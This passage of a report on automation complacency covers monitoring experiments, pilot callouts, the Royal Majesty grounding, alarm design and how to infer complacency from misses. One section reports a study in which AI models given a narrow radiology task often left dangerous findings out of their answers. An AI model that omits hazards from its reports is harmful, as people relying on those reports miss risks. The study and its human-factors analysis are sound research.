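The 1992 report also provides independent evidence that attention freed from an automated task is useful elsewhere. In one experiment, the computer took over one of the three tasks at a time. People tracked the target more accurately when the computer was handling the meters or the fuel, and they monitored the meters better when it was handling the tracking or the fuel. These benefits shrank with practice. The experimenters also asked people to report small lapses by the automation. People noticed half of the lapses in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and only a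 quarter in fuel management.

People also hand over more work to automation when they are busy. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which students could choose to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers while they kept a marker on target. About 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent under a high workload. The proportion did not fall after the automation failed, which is harder to defend as a sensible use of attention.

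By Moray's definition, shifting attention is complacent only if the operator then looks less often than is optimal. The 1993 experimenters never set an optimal rate, and doing so would have been difficult. They told participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel, but also to supervise the computer and respond to anything it missed, without saying how many missed faults a given improvement in tracking was worth. The faults corrected themselves after ten seconds and damaged nothing, so a participant who took literally the instruction to focus on the other tasks could argue that he had done as he was told.

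The experiment offers a partial answer to Moray, even without an optimal rate for comparison. The people whose computer varied in reliability had the same instructions as those whose computer was constant, and they caught far more of its failures, yet their tracking and fuel scores were not significantly worse. If they could catch 82 per cent of failures without doing worse on their other tasks, the people who caught 33 per cent could probably have caught more without doing worse either. Anyone who can improve on one task without doing worse on another is not at the optimum, whatever the tasks are worth. On this argument, the people with the constant computer were monitoring badly, and if they did so by looking less often, they were complacent in Moray's sense.

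This is the best case for complacency that the detection scores allow, but it has gaps. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss in tracking or fuel management, especially since fuel scores varied enormously from person to person in the companion experiment. Closer monitoring may also have taken effort that did not show up in any score, and people who expect to spend two hours at a task have some reason to save effort. The argument also assumes that fewer looks caused the misses, which nobody measured.

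The two groups also had different information, which might partly excuse the participants. People whose computer varied in reliability had seen it do badly for spells, so they had good reason to watch it, whereas people whose computer caught 87.5 per cent of faults throughout had less reason. This does not excuse the people whose computer caught only 56.25 per cent. It missed a fault about once every 86 seconds for over an hour and a half, and they still overlooked roughly two thirds of those faults.

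Their results also fit poorly with the everyday meaning of complacency, since it is hard to see how anybody could be content with a computer that fails nearly half the time. Some participants may have given up on the meters and put their effort into the tasks they could do well.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

After the L-1011 crash near Miami in 1972, airlines gave the two pilots in a cockpit separate roles. One flies the aircraft, and the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches for problems. The pilot monitoring also has to call out certain altitudes as the aircraft reaches or leaves them. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed how well 16 working Boeing 747 pilots did this in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

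The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or about a quarter, with an experimenter sitting behind them, and only one pilot made all of his. They made 82 per cent of callouts when they were free to monitor as the callout came due, but 42 per cent when they were talking to air traffic control or the other pilot, or operating the aircraft's systems.

These other activities were part of the job. Pilots were busy with them at 22 per cent of the moments when the experimenter checked and 19 per cent of the moments when a callout was due, so they do not appear to have arranged their work around the callouts. Often they could not have, because controllers expect an answer when they call.

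Casner and Schooler also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. In 36 per cent of cases, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight. During the arrival phase, when callouts followed one another with few breaks, pilots who next reported an unrelated thought had made 68 per cent of their callouts, compared with 91 per cent for those who next reported thinking about the flight. During the approach, the pattern reversed, with 92 per cent for the first group and 70 per cent for the second.

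The approach gave pilots more time with no callout pending, and 32 of their 38 stray thoughts fell in those breaks. This looks sensible, because experienced pilots know roughly when an altitude will need their attention and can let their minds drift until then. Their minds also began to drift at the start of each flight. Casner and Schooler suggest this is because pilots, unlike newcomers to a laboratory task, already know how often they will be needed.

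With the highest level of automation switched on, both pilots were mostly watching the aircraft fly itself, but how often their minds wandered still depended on their role. Pilots assigned to fly reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those assigned to monitor. An airline that adds a second person to monitor may therefore benefit less than it expects.

The paper sorts the 35 misses by what was going on around them:

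| Circumstances of the miss | Number of misses |
|---|---|
| Other work only | 9 |
| Unrelated thoughts only | 8 |
| Both | 6 |
| Neither | 12 |

These counts are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. Pilots who were free to monitor still missed 18 per cent of their callouts, so about five of the 15 misses during other work might have happened anyway. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 14 of the 35 misses (40 per cent), barely more than the 36 per cent across all their reports. The difference during the arrival phase is better evidence that mind wandering causes misses, but the experimenter recorded those thoughts up to two minutes after the callout was due.

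The 12 unexplained misses show that pilots can fail even when they seem diligent. Casner and Schooler suggest that diligence can itself lead to failure, because people who stare at a display for long periods get worse at monitoring it. Their own pilots' performance did not fall between the first callout and the third, perhaps because each flight lasted only about 16 minutes and other work kept interrupting the monitoring. So the evidence for a decline comes from the earlier laboratory research.

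A weak signal probably doesn't explain most of these misses, since a pilot can easily read his altitude and often knows in advance which altitude to call out. But some of the pilots may have looked at the altimeter in time and still said nothing. Einstein and colleagues found in 2003 that even a brief interruption can make people forget something they meant to do. A pilot who reads the altitude, answers the radio and then forgets to call it out has monitored the aircraft and recognised the signal, but the experimenter records the same miss as for a pilot who never looked.

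## How displays and alarms cause misses

An operator can check a display on time and pay attention and still miss a fault because of her equipment. The display may not show the fault, or may show it so faintly or briefly that few people would notice. An alarm system may give so many false alarms that she stops responding to it. Most of these problems affected the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on the voyage when it ran aground in 1995, although its officers also neglected checks that could have prevented the grounding.

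### The *Royal Majesty*

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. The following evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains what happened in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

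The ship's GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to the autopilot, which corrected the course for wind and current. About an hour into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from an earlier one using speed and heading. These estimates did not allow for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west-south-west for about 33 hours.

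The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second. It displayed the letters SOL and DR, which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the marking. It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they never saw them.

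### How equipment hides a fault

A display can cause a miss by not showing a fault at all. Officers on the Royal Majesty spent most of their time at a central console, where a map showed the ship on its planned track. The map looked the same after the GPS failed, so an officer could have watched it all night without learning of the failure. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected other equipment to read the marking for invalid data, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS to send blank data or none. The industry standard did not specify how a receiver should indicate that it was using dead reckoning.

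A warning can also be too small, too brief or in the wrong place. The letters SOL and DR appeared on a screen about three inches high in the chart room, behind the console, and were much smaller than the normal information around them. The NTSB thought an officer at the console probably could not have heard the one-second chirp. An officer who spent two minutes of every hour in the chart room would have had about a one in thirty chance of being there when it sounded. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them, which such an officer would have heard on his next visit.

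The letters, however, stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers plotted their position on a chart from that screen every hour, so if they kept to this schedule, they looked at it more than 30 times while the letters were there. They seem to have read the coordinates and ignored the rest. A record of their eye movements might have shown that they looked at the GPS often enough.

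A failed sensor may also produce readings that look normal. When the radar picture froze at Miami in 1976, a controller might have noticed that the aircraft had stopped moving. But the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS position kept moving at a believable speed in the expected direction, and it was displayed in figures of the same size and format as real satellite positions.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, but this failure did not trigger it. The alarm sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the cable had failed, both positions depended on the same compass and speed readings, so they were almost identical. On earlier voyages, poor satellite reception had made the GPS position jump about and had usually set off the alarm. The officers had therefore learned to expect the alarm whenever the GPS was unreliable,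 but a missing signal did not set it off.

Some displays indicate a change of mode only by changing a label. On the *Royal Majesty*, the letters DR changed the meaning of every position on the GPS screen, but the positions themselves looked the same. The NTSB compares this with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. French investigators found that the pilots had confused two modes and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. The displays for the two modes were almost identical, so a pilot who checked his entry without looking at the label could easily have thought it was right.

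### Alarms that are usually false

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen SOL and DR many times during spells of poor reception, which generally lasted a few minutes. The NTSB suggested that they might have learned to pay little attention to the letters. People can learn to ignore a loud alarm in the same way, even if it detects nearly every fault.

Suppose a machine has a fault on 1 check in 1,000. Its alarm sounds on 99 per cent of checks with a fault and on 5 per cent of those without one. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also sounds on 4,995 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2 per cent, are genuine.

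An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 98 per cent of the time, but she will miss every fault the alarm detects. If she cannot tell which alarms are genuine, responding is worthwhile only if a missed fault is more than about 50 times as harmful as a wasted response.

Making the alarm detect every fault would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are genuine, because it would add only one more genuine alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the proportion to about half. Doing this without missing more faults would require a better sensor or a better way of interpreting its readings, because raising the alarm's threshold alone would make it miss more faults.

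### An alarm and a person as one system

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best balance between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detection system, and found that this threshold is not the best one for the two together.

The alarm and the person work in series if the person investigates only when the alarm sounds. The overall chance of detecting a fault is then the probability that the alarm detects it multiplied by the probability that the person then confirms it. The alarm's threshold also affects the second probability, because it determines how many alarms the person has to deal with.

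The following table shows the hypothetical alarm at three thresholds, over 100,000 checks that include 100 faults. The operator has time to investigate 1,000 alarms. She cannot tell in advance which are real, but she recognises every fault she investigates.

| Alarm threshold | Faults the alarm detects | False alarms | Genuine alarms, as a share of all alarms | Faults the operator finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
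| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 19 |
| Medium | 95 | 999 | 9% | 87 |
| High | 81 | 100 | 45% | 81 |

With this operator, the low threshold leads to 81 missed faults, compared with 13 at the medium threshold. If a missed fault were about 3,900 times as harmful as a false alarm, an engineer might still choose the low threshold to prevent misses, because it would be the best one for an alarm that worked alone, for example by shutting the machine down automatically.

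If the operator has plenty of time, the best threshold may instead be lower than it would be for the alarm alone. Suppose faults are present on 1 per cent of checks, a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the alarm has a sensitivity (d′) of 2. Alone, at its best threshold, the alarm misses 26 per cent of faults and sounds on 9 per cent of fault-free checks. Now suppose a person investigates every alarm, using separate evidence that is just as good, and applies the best criterion for deciding whether there is a fault. If the alarm's threshold stays the same, the pair miss 29 per cent of faults and raise false alarms on 3.5 per cent of fault-free checks. If the threshold is lowered so that the alarm sounds on a quarter of fault-free checks, the pair miss 18 per cent of faults and raise false alarms on 6 per cent of fault-free checks. Lowering the threshold reduces the pair's total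 harm by about a sixth, because the person can reject most of the extra false alarms.

The best alarm setting depends on the operator's workload and how she responds. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by accounting for workload when they set the alarm.

A person is also more likely to catch an alarm's mistakes if their evidence is separate from the alarm's. Sorkin and Woods allowed for some overlap in the noise affecting the two. A second detector with exactly the same evidence as the first repeats its mistakes. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot was such a detector after the cable failed, because it checked one dead-reckoning position against another.

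A reliable alarm also gives an operator good reason to change her criterion. If the alarm detects 99 per cent of faults and sounds in 5 per cent of cases without a fault, an operator with a d′ of 2 and evidence independent of the alarm's should lower her criterion by about 1.5 standard deviations when it sounds and raise it by about 2.3 when it is silent. A slightly odd reading seems much less worrying while the alarm is silent, so even an ideal observer is more likely to overlook a fault that the alarm has missed.

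Real people may not adjust by the right amount. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes Robinson and Sorkin's earlier account, in which people shift their criterion in the direction of an aid's advice but not far enough. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. A designer who assumes that operators respond ideally could therefore choose the wrong threshold.

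### What the ship's officers checked

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers regularly checked the ship's position, but mostly against data from the same faulty GPS. Their hourly plots agreed with the map on the console because both used GPS positions. The master visited the bridge several times, looked at the plots and the map, and was satisfied.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. Near the US coast, the officers expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to agree to within about 500 metres. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the two positions would have been about 14 miles apart by five o'clock on the second afternoon, and anyone comparing them would have seen that the difference was not noise.

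The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at five and six o'clock and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who took over at eight, said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, which would have worked only if he had another way of knowing that the GPS had failed.

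At about 6:45 pm the chief officer also had the bad luck to see a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer had much clearer warnings. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have failed to detect it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was on its 6-mile range, and the 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it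 might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

There is a strong case that the officers monitored Loran-C less often than was optimal. Both receivers were in the chart room, where the officers already went every hour, so comparing the two positions would have taken only moments. But the company's written rules required only that officers check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, without specifying how. Poor monitoring of Loran-C also does not explain why the officers missed the letters on the GPS screen, which they looked at regularly, or why the second officer ignored the lookouts.

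The NTSB's probable cause had four parts: the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the company's failure to train them properly to use it, deficiencies in the system's design, installation and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It named weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors. It did not assign a percentage to any of these.

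The NTSB found that the officers could have avoided the grounding by following long-established good practice. It also found that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly designed for the people who used it. Both findings can be true, because the accident could happen only if the equipment and the officers both failed to catch the error. Dividing the blame by percentage would therefore have been hard to justify.

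"Overreliance" is open to some of the same objections as "complacency", since it does not specify how much reliance would have been right. But the investigators did offer a reason for it, which was that the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, so the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source. Similarly, people in the 1993 experiment on complacency, which the NTSB cites, missed more failures when a computer's reliability was constant.

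### Moving the display does not solve the problem

Poor design alone does not seem to explain the misses in that experiment, because the effect remained when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the meters to the centre of the screen in 1997.

*Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Duley and colleagues, also from 1997, that superimposed the automated task on the manual one so that people had both in view. They still missed failures. Maehigashi and colleagues call this an attention failure, as opposed to a fixation failure, in which the problem is outside the person's view.

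These results don't rule out other flaws in the display's design. Superimposing two tasks may also make each harder to see, and moving a meter doesn't make a brief fault last longer.

The superimposed display also makes it hard to define complacency by how often people look at the automated task. If their eyes were already on the task, counting their looks would not show whether they were monitoring it. The officers who read coordinates from a screen that also displayed SOL and DR may have had the same kind of attention failure.

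In Maehigashi and colleagues' own experiment, the kind of failure greatly affected how quickly students took over from an automated system, even though the display stayed the same. Thirty-five students searched for letters on a screen while the system steered a circle along a line on it. When the automation suddenly stopped, the students took over after about one second. When it faded over 40 seconds, they took over 23 to 25 seconds after the fade began. But by then the circle was only about 10 pixels from the line, compared with about 20 after a sudden failure, so much of the delay was probably because there was little to see at first.

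The students who preferred manual control reacted more slowly to sudden failures when they were busy, the opposite of what one might expect if people who like automation are more complacent. This correlation appeared in only one of four conditions, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The experiment also measured complacency by how people responded to failures, not by how often they looked, so it cannot show that the slower students were monitoring less.

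### Whether to show more

Designers can remedy a hidden state by displaying it, but reading the added information takes time away from the operator's other displays. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any of these tasks but did them imperfectly, with a target score of 80 per cent on most. In the "transparent" conditions, but not the "opaque" ones, an extra panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the levels at which the automation would step in or hand a task back. The automation either suggested a handover and let the aviator decide (voluntary) or made the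 change itself (forced). Every aviator completed a ten-minute session in each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload and made people worse at multitasking and at monitoring the warning lights. They also concluded that opaque displays gave people a better understanding of the current situation and of what would happen next. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default, but their own averages contradict several of their conclusions.

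| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for monitoring warning lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the current situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

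Higher numbers are better in the first four rows. On average, the aviators monitored the lights slightly better with the transparent display and were much better at multitasking and prediction. Only their understanding of the current situation was worse. A statistical analysis that combines many measures can find a difference between displays even when some measures improve and others worsen, but that difference does not mean performance was worse on the measures with higher scores. Unless the averages contain an error, the study does not support a general recommendation to hide what the automation is doing.

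The evidence for voluntary handovers is more consistent, since they were associated with better understanding on both kinds of display. This may be partly because one question asked which tasks had been automated, and an aviator who had switched on the automation himself would have been more likely to know.

The last row of the table shows that the aviators looked at the automated fuel task about half as much with voluntary handovers. Vogl and colleagues treated this as a sign of greater, well-judged trust. But the automation was far from perfect, and a researcher studying complacency might conclude that the aviators monitored it too little. We cannot tell which interpretation is right without an optimal rate of looking for comparison.

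### Hazards that an AI system leaves out

When a person relies on an automated system's written report, the system can hide a hazard by leaving it out. Shin tested this in a June 2026 preprint, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, using 64 invented radiology cases described in text. Each case included a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure.

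When Shin asked four AI models to report all clinically significant findings, they almost always included the dangerous one. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. As expected, none of them reported it when told to mention only the nodule.

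Shin found a similar pattern with 12 chest images, each with a star or a faint disc added. When asked to count pairs of ribs, the two GPT models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything in the image, the four models mentioned the star in 79 to 96 per cent of cases.

Shin compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to notice another. In one study Shin cites, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in it, although many had looked straight at the gorilla. The models may simply have been following a narrow instruction. Shin replies that people also overlook things because of the task they have been given, and limits the claim to what the models report, not what they perceive.

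The distinction makes little difference to somebody who sees only the report. If a model mentions 8 per cent of the dangerous findings, a doctor who relies only on its answers will miss the other 92 per cent, however often or carefully she reads them. She could find the hazard by examining the scan herself, but Shin suggests that people who trust a system may be less likely to do so. The experiments included no doctors, so they provide no direct evidence of this.

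The exact rates may not apply to other systems. The radiology cases came from templates, and Shin used two language models to judge the answers, with some checks by hand. The two models agreed closely, but they could share the same mistakes. Two of the 12 images were not radiographs and some were duplicates, but removing these did not reverse the results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Across all of Shin's experiments, the effect ranged from minimal to complete among seven models, and one model consistently reported hazards despite a narrow task.

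Shin also tested a remedy in which a separate AI process checked for important findings the first answer had omitted. It recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. Its value in a hospital would depend partly on how many unimportant findings it also raised, since a doctor given a long list of them would face much the same problem as the operator with 5,094 alarms.

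## How to tell too little looking from a signal that was hard to detect

If an investigator blames a missed fault on the operator's complacency, and his only evidence of complacency is that she missed the fault, the explanation is circular. It would fit any miss, however carefully the operator had monitored the system. He needs evidence of how she monitored that does not depend on the outcome, such as a recording of her eye movements or a log of the readings she opened.

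### Inferring a cause from its effect

Researchers can make the same circular argument. If an experimenter labels everyone who misses a failure as complacent, and then reports that complacent people miss more failures, they have learned nothing about monitoring.

A miss is evidence of complacency to the extent that complacent operators miss the signal more often than good monitors do. Inferring a cause from its effect in this way is not always circular. For example, a doctor can infer flu from a fever and also explain the fever by the flu, because fevers are more common in people with flu and she can test for the virus separately.

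### How much one miss shows

Suppose the best interval between looks at a gauge is 10 seconds, as Senders's rule required for a slow needle, and a complacent operator looks every 20 seconds. Suppose also that one in five operators at the plant is complacent, so before taking the miss into account, the investigator puts the chance that the operator who missed the signal is complacent at 20 per cent. Assume that everyone looks at regular intervals and that complacent operators are as good as the others at recognising a fault when they look at it.

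On a poor gauge, a fault shows for only three seconds and d′ is 1. At that d′, the ideal observer described earlier recognises 43 per cent of the faults she looks at. A good monitor has a 30 per cent chance of looking in time and a 43 per cent chance of recognising the fault if she does, so she detects 13 per cent of faults and misses 87 per cent. A complacent operator is half as likely to look in time and misses 94 per cent.

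If 1,000 operators each faced one such fault, about 187 of the 200 complacent ones and about 697 of the 800 good ones would miss it. Of the 884 who missed it, 21 per cent would be complacent, so a miss raises the investigator's estimate of the chance that the operator was complacent from 20 per cent to 21.

On a good gauge, the fault shows for ten seconds and d′ is 3. A good monitor always looks in time but still misses 10 per cent of faults, while a complacent operator misses 55 per cent. Of the 190 operators who missed the fault, 110 (58 per cent) would be complacent. The table also includes the two cases in between.

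| How long the fault shows | Sensitivity (d′) | Good monitor misses | Complacent operator misses | Chance of complacency after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 | 87% | 94% | 21% |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 73% | 87% | 23% |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 57% | 79% | 26% |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 10% | 55% | 58% |

A miss is good evidence of complacency only if the signal was clear and lasted long enough for an operator who was monitoring well to catch it. Improving only the signal's clarity or only its duration hardly strengthens that evidence.

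Even if complacent operators never looked at the poor gauge, a miss would raise the estimated probability that an operator was complacent to only 22 per cent, because good monitors miss nearly as many faults on that gauge. If they never looked at the good gauge, a miss would raise it to 71 per cent.

Several misses are stronger evidence of complacency than one, but an operator would have to miss 24 faults in a row on the poor gauge to provide as much evidence as a single miss on the good gauge.

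Catching a fault is also evidence about whether an operator is complacent. In all four cases a complacent operator is half as likely as a good monitor to catch it, so one catch lowers the chance of complacency from 20 per cent to 11, whatever the quality of the gauge. On the poor gauge, one catch is therefore much stronger evidence than one miss, but accident files usually include only the misses.

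The answer also depends on what the investigator believed beforehand. If he thought that 5 per cent of operators were complacent, a miss on the good gauge would raise his estimate of the chance that this operator was complacent to 22 per cent, and if he thought that half were, it would rise to 85 per cent. Two investigators could therefore both reason correctly about the same accident and reach very different conclusions. Few plants have any record of how many of their operators look too seldom.

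The example leaves out the possibility that complacent operators also need more evidence before they report a fault. If they do, a miss is stronger evidence of complacency than these figures suggest. An investigator could improve on the figures by replaying the fault to other operators, telling them when to look, and counting how many recognise it. These operators would probably do better than usual because they would know they were being tested, so if half of them still missed the fault, the investigator would have good reason to suspect the display.

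### Recording where people look

Eye tracking can show how often and for how long a person looked at a display, and whether she looked while the signal was there. The 1993 experiment on complacency lacked this information. Two engineers in Toronto collected it when they repeated the experiment, and they describe the results in Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), a chapter in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* that further analyzes the data.

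Participants did the same three tasks with a computer whose reliability stayed high, stayed low or switched between the two. An infrared tracker recorded 30 times a second which part of the screen they were looking at.

People whose computer was consistently very reliable detected the fewest of its failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than either of the other groups. Everyone had the same gauges, so looking less probably explains at least part of their poor detection. The difference in looking is much better evidence of a change in monitoring than the detection scores alone, but it does not show that they looked less than they should have.

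To find out, Bagheri and Jamieson needed an optimum, and the model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was their attempt to calculate one. They assumed that each look lasts one second, so a person can make at most one look a second and every look at the gauges takes time from the joystick or the fuel. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the three tasks, then x + y + z cannot exceed 1, and the best strategy is the one that minimises

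total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

Each cost runs from 1, when a person never looks at the task and gets everything wrong, to 0, when he looks at nothing else and gets everything right. For the gauges, the cost is the share of the computer's failures he misses. For the other two tasks, it is the share of time the aircraft or the fuel is outside its limits.

To find how quickly each cost falls as looking increases, Bagheri and Jamieson proposed test sessions in which an operator looks at a task for one second at fixed intervals. They fitted a smooth curve through three such measurements. The curve also gives the miss rate to expect at each rate of looking, a use they do not discuss. An operator who looks on a fixed schedule can miss failures only because of the timing of the looks or the difficulty of the signal. If people told to look every ten seconds miss 20 per cent of failures, and a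 participant who chooses to look equally often misses 60 per cent, the rate of looking cannot explain the difference.

The model implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the computer is, and the people with the very reliable computer were judged by that standard. But this result follows largely from how the model counts misses. Missing half of the failures means one miss every ten minutes with the more reliable computer and three or four with the less reliable one, yet the model assigns both the same penalty, 0.5.

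This is fair if the aim is to do equally well on three equally important tasks, as participants had been told. In a real plant, it is more likely that each missed failure does the same harm. In that case, people with the better computer gain less from each look and should look less often, so some of the reduction in looking that counts against them in the model may have been sensible.

Experienced professionals show a similar pattern. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. A computer aid warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than with no aid.

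The controllers who missed the conflict also looked less at the part of the screen where they could have found it. This supports the view that relying on the aid reduced monitoring. In the 1989 radar study, by contrast, students with an aid seem to have scanned about as much as students without one.

Catching a failure can lead people to look more often, which distorts a comparison with people who missed it. Somebody who notices two aircraft converging, for example, will keep looking at them. A fair count of looks has to stop at detection or cover a period before the conflict appeared. Even then, some people will have looked at the right moment by luck, and those who missed the conflict may look just as often as the others on other days.

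The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Researchers often report the percentage of time a person spends looking at a display. Suppose two operators each spend 30 per cent of their time looking at a gauge, one for three seconds in every ten and the other for three minutes in every ten. The first will always look during a ten-second fault, but the second will look during only about 32 per cent of such faults.

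Some researchers think that skilled pilots take in more information at each glance. If so, an expert could spend less time looking at an instrument than a beginner and monitor it just as well. An investigator who compared only their total looking times might wrongly call the expert complacent.

Eye tracking can also be used to test what causes misses. In one experiment, 25 military students monitored a simulated intelligence display while a computer followed their gaze and highlighted critical changes they had overlooked. They performed significantly better with this help, which suggests some of their misses came from looking in the wrong place. But the highlighting also made the changes easier to see. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could direct people's eyes to the right area without altering how the change looks.

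### Recording what people open and check

On some equipment, an operator has to call up a reading before she can see it, and the computer can log each request. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this to measure complacency directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. In their experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings each person called up.

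They recorded this separately from whether people followed bad advice, which they assessed when the aid's diagnosis was wrong. Their measure therefore avoids circular reasoning, because it can identify a person as complacent even when the aid is right and no harm follows.

Participants generally checked less than they needed to. Those who followed false advice tended to have checked least, but checking too little did not always lead to an error. Participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more than the others, though not enough to rule out all errors.

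The measure counts anything short of full verification as insufficient, which is stricter than Moray's optimum. If verifying a diagnosis takes five readings and the aid is wrong once in a thousand diagnoses, an operator with other urgent work may do better to check two readings, or to check one diagnosis in ten completely. Bahner and colleagues' result shows that people fell short of a clear standard, but whether they could have used their time better depends on how long checking took and how much harm a missed error would have done.

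This kind of log also records only that a reading was on the screen, not that the operator took it in. An operator who clicks through five readings in two seconds gets full credit for checking them, while one who reasonably relies on a value remembered from a minute ago loses credit. Hiding readings behind clicks also makes each check take more effort, so people may check less often than they would on a panel where everything is in view.

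Machines also record whether people carry out required checks. Aerossurance mentions a report by the US National Business Aviation Association in which flight data showed that business pilots often skipped the required flight-control check before take-off. The recorders captured this on flights that ended safely, so the association could learn how common the omission was. If a crew then crashed after skipping the check, investigators would know whether skipping it was unusual.

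The data cannot show why pilots skip the check. They may trust the aircraft, be in a hurry, or have a checklist that puts the item at a busy moment. Paper records are less reliable than automatic ones because someone can tick a box without looking. An investigator should ask about a row of ticks all made in the same minute.

### Looking without seeing

An operator can look at the evidence and still miss it, as seems to have happened with the letters on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS screen.

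Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) examined this in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour flight in a full simulator, with events designed to challenge their understanding of the automation. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions and assessed how well they understood the automation.

The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the labels showing what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice when the system changed mode by itself. An investigator with only the eye-tracking data might reasonably suspect that they looked at the labels too rarely.

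But in other cases pilots looked at a label and did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues traced the problems partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe, and partly to gaps in pilots' knowledge of complicated modes. If a pilot reads a mode label correctly but does not know that the aircraft will ignore an altitude limit in that mode, looking again will not help. The pilot needs training or a display that shows the consequence.

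The gaps in knowledge might also explain some of the failures to look. A pilot has less reason to look at a label he cannot interpret. Eye tracking would show that he seldom looked at it, and a company might blame his attitude even though the display or the training had made looking less useful.

Even people who are trying to find changes miss some of them. In one simulation, participants watching an airspace display for critical changes, such as the arrival of a new aircraft, missed about 13 per cent of them. Changes are particularly hard to notice when several things on a display change at once, because the other movements mask the one that would normally attract the eye. An investigator should expect anyone monitoring such a display to miss some changes.

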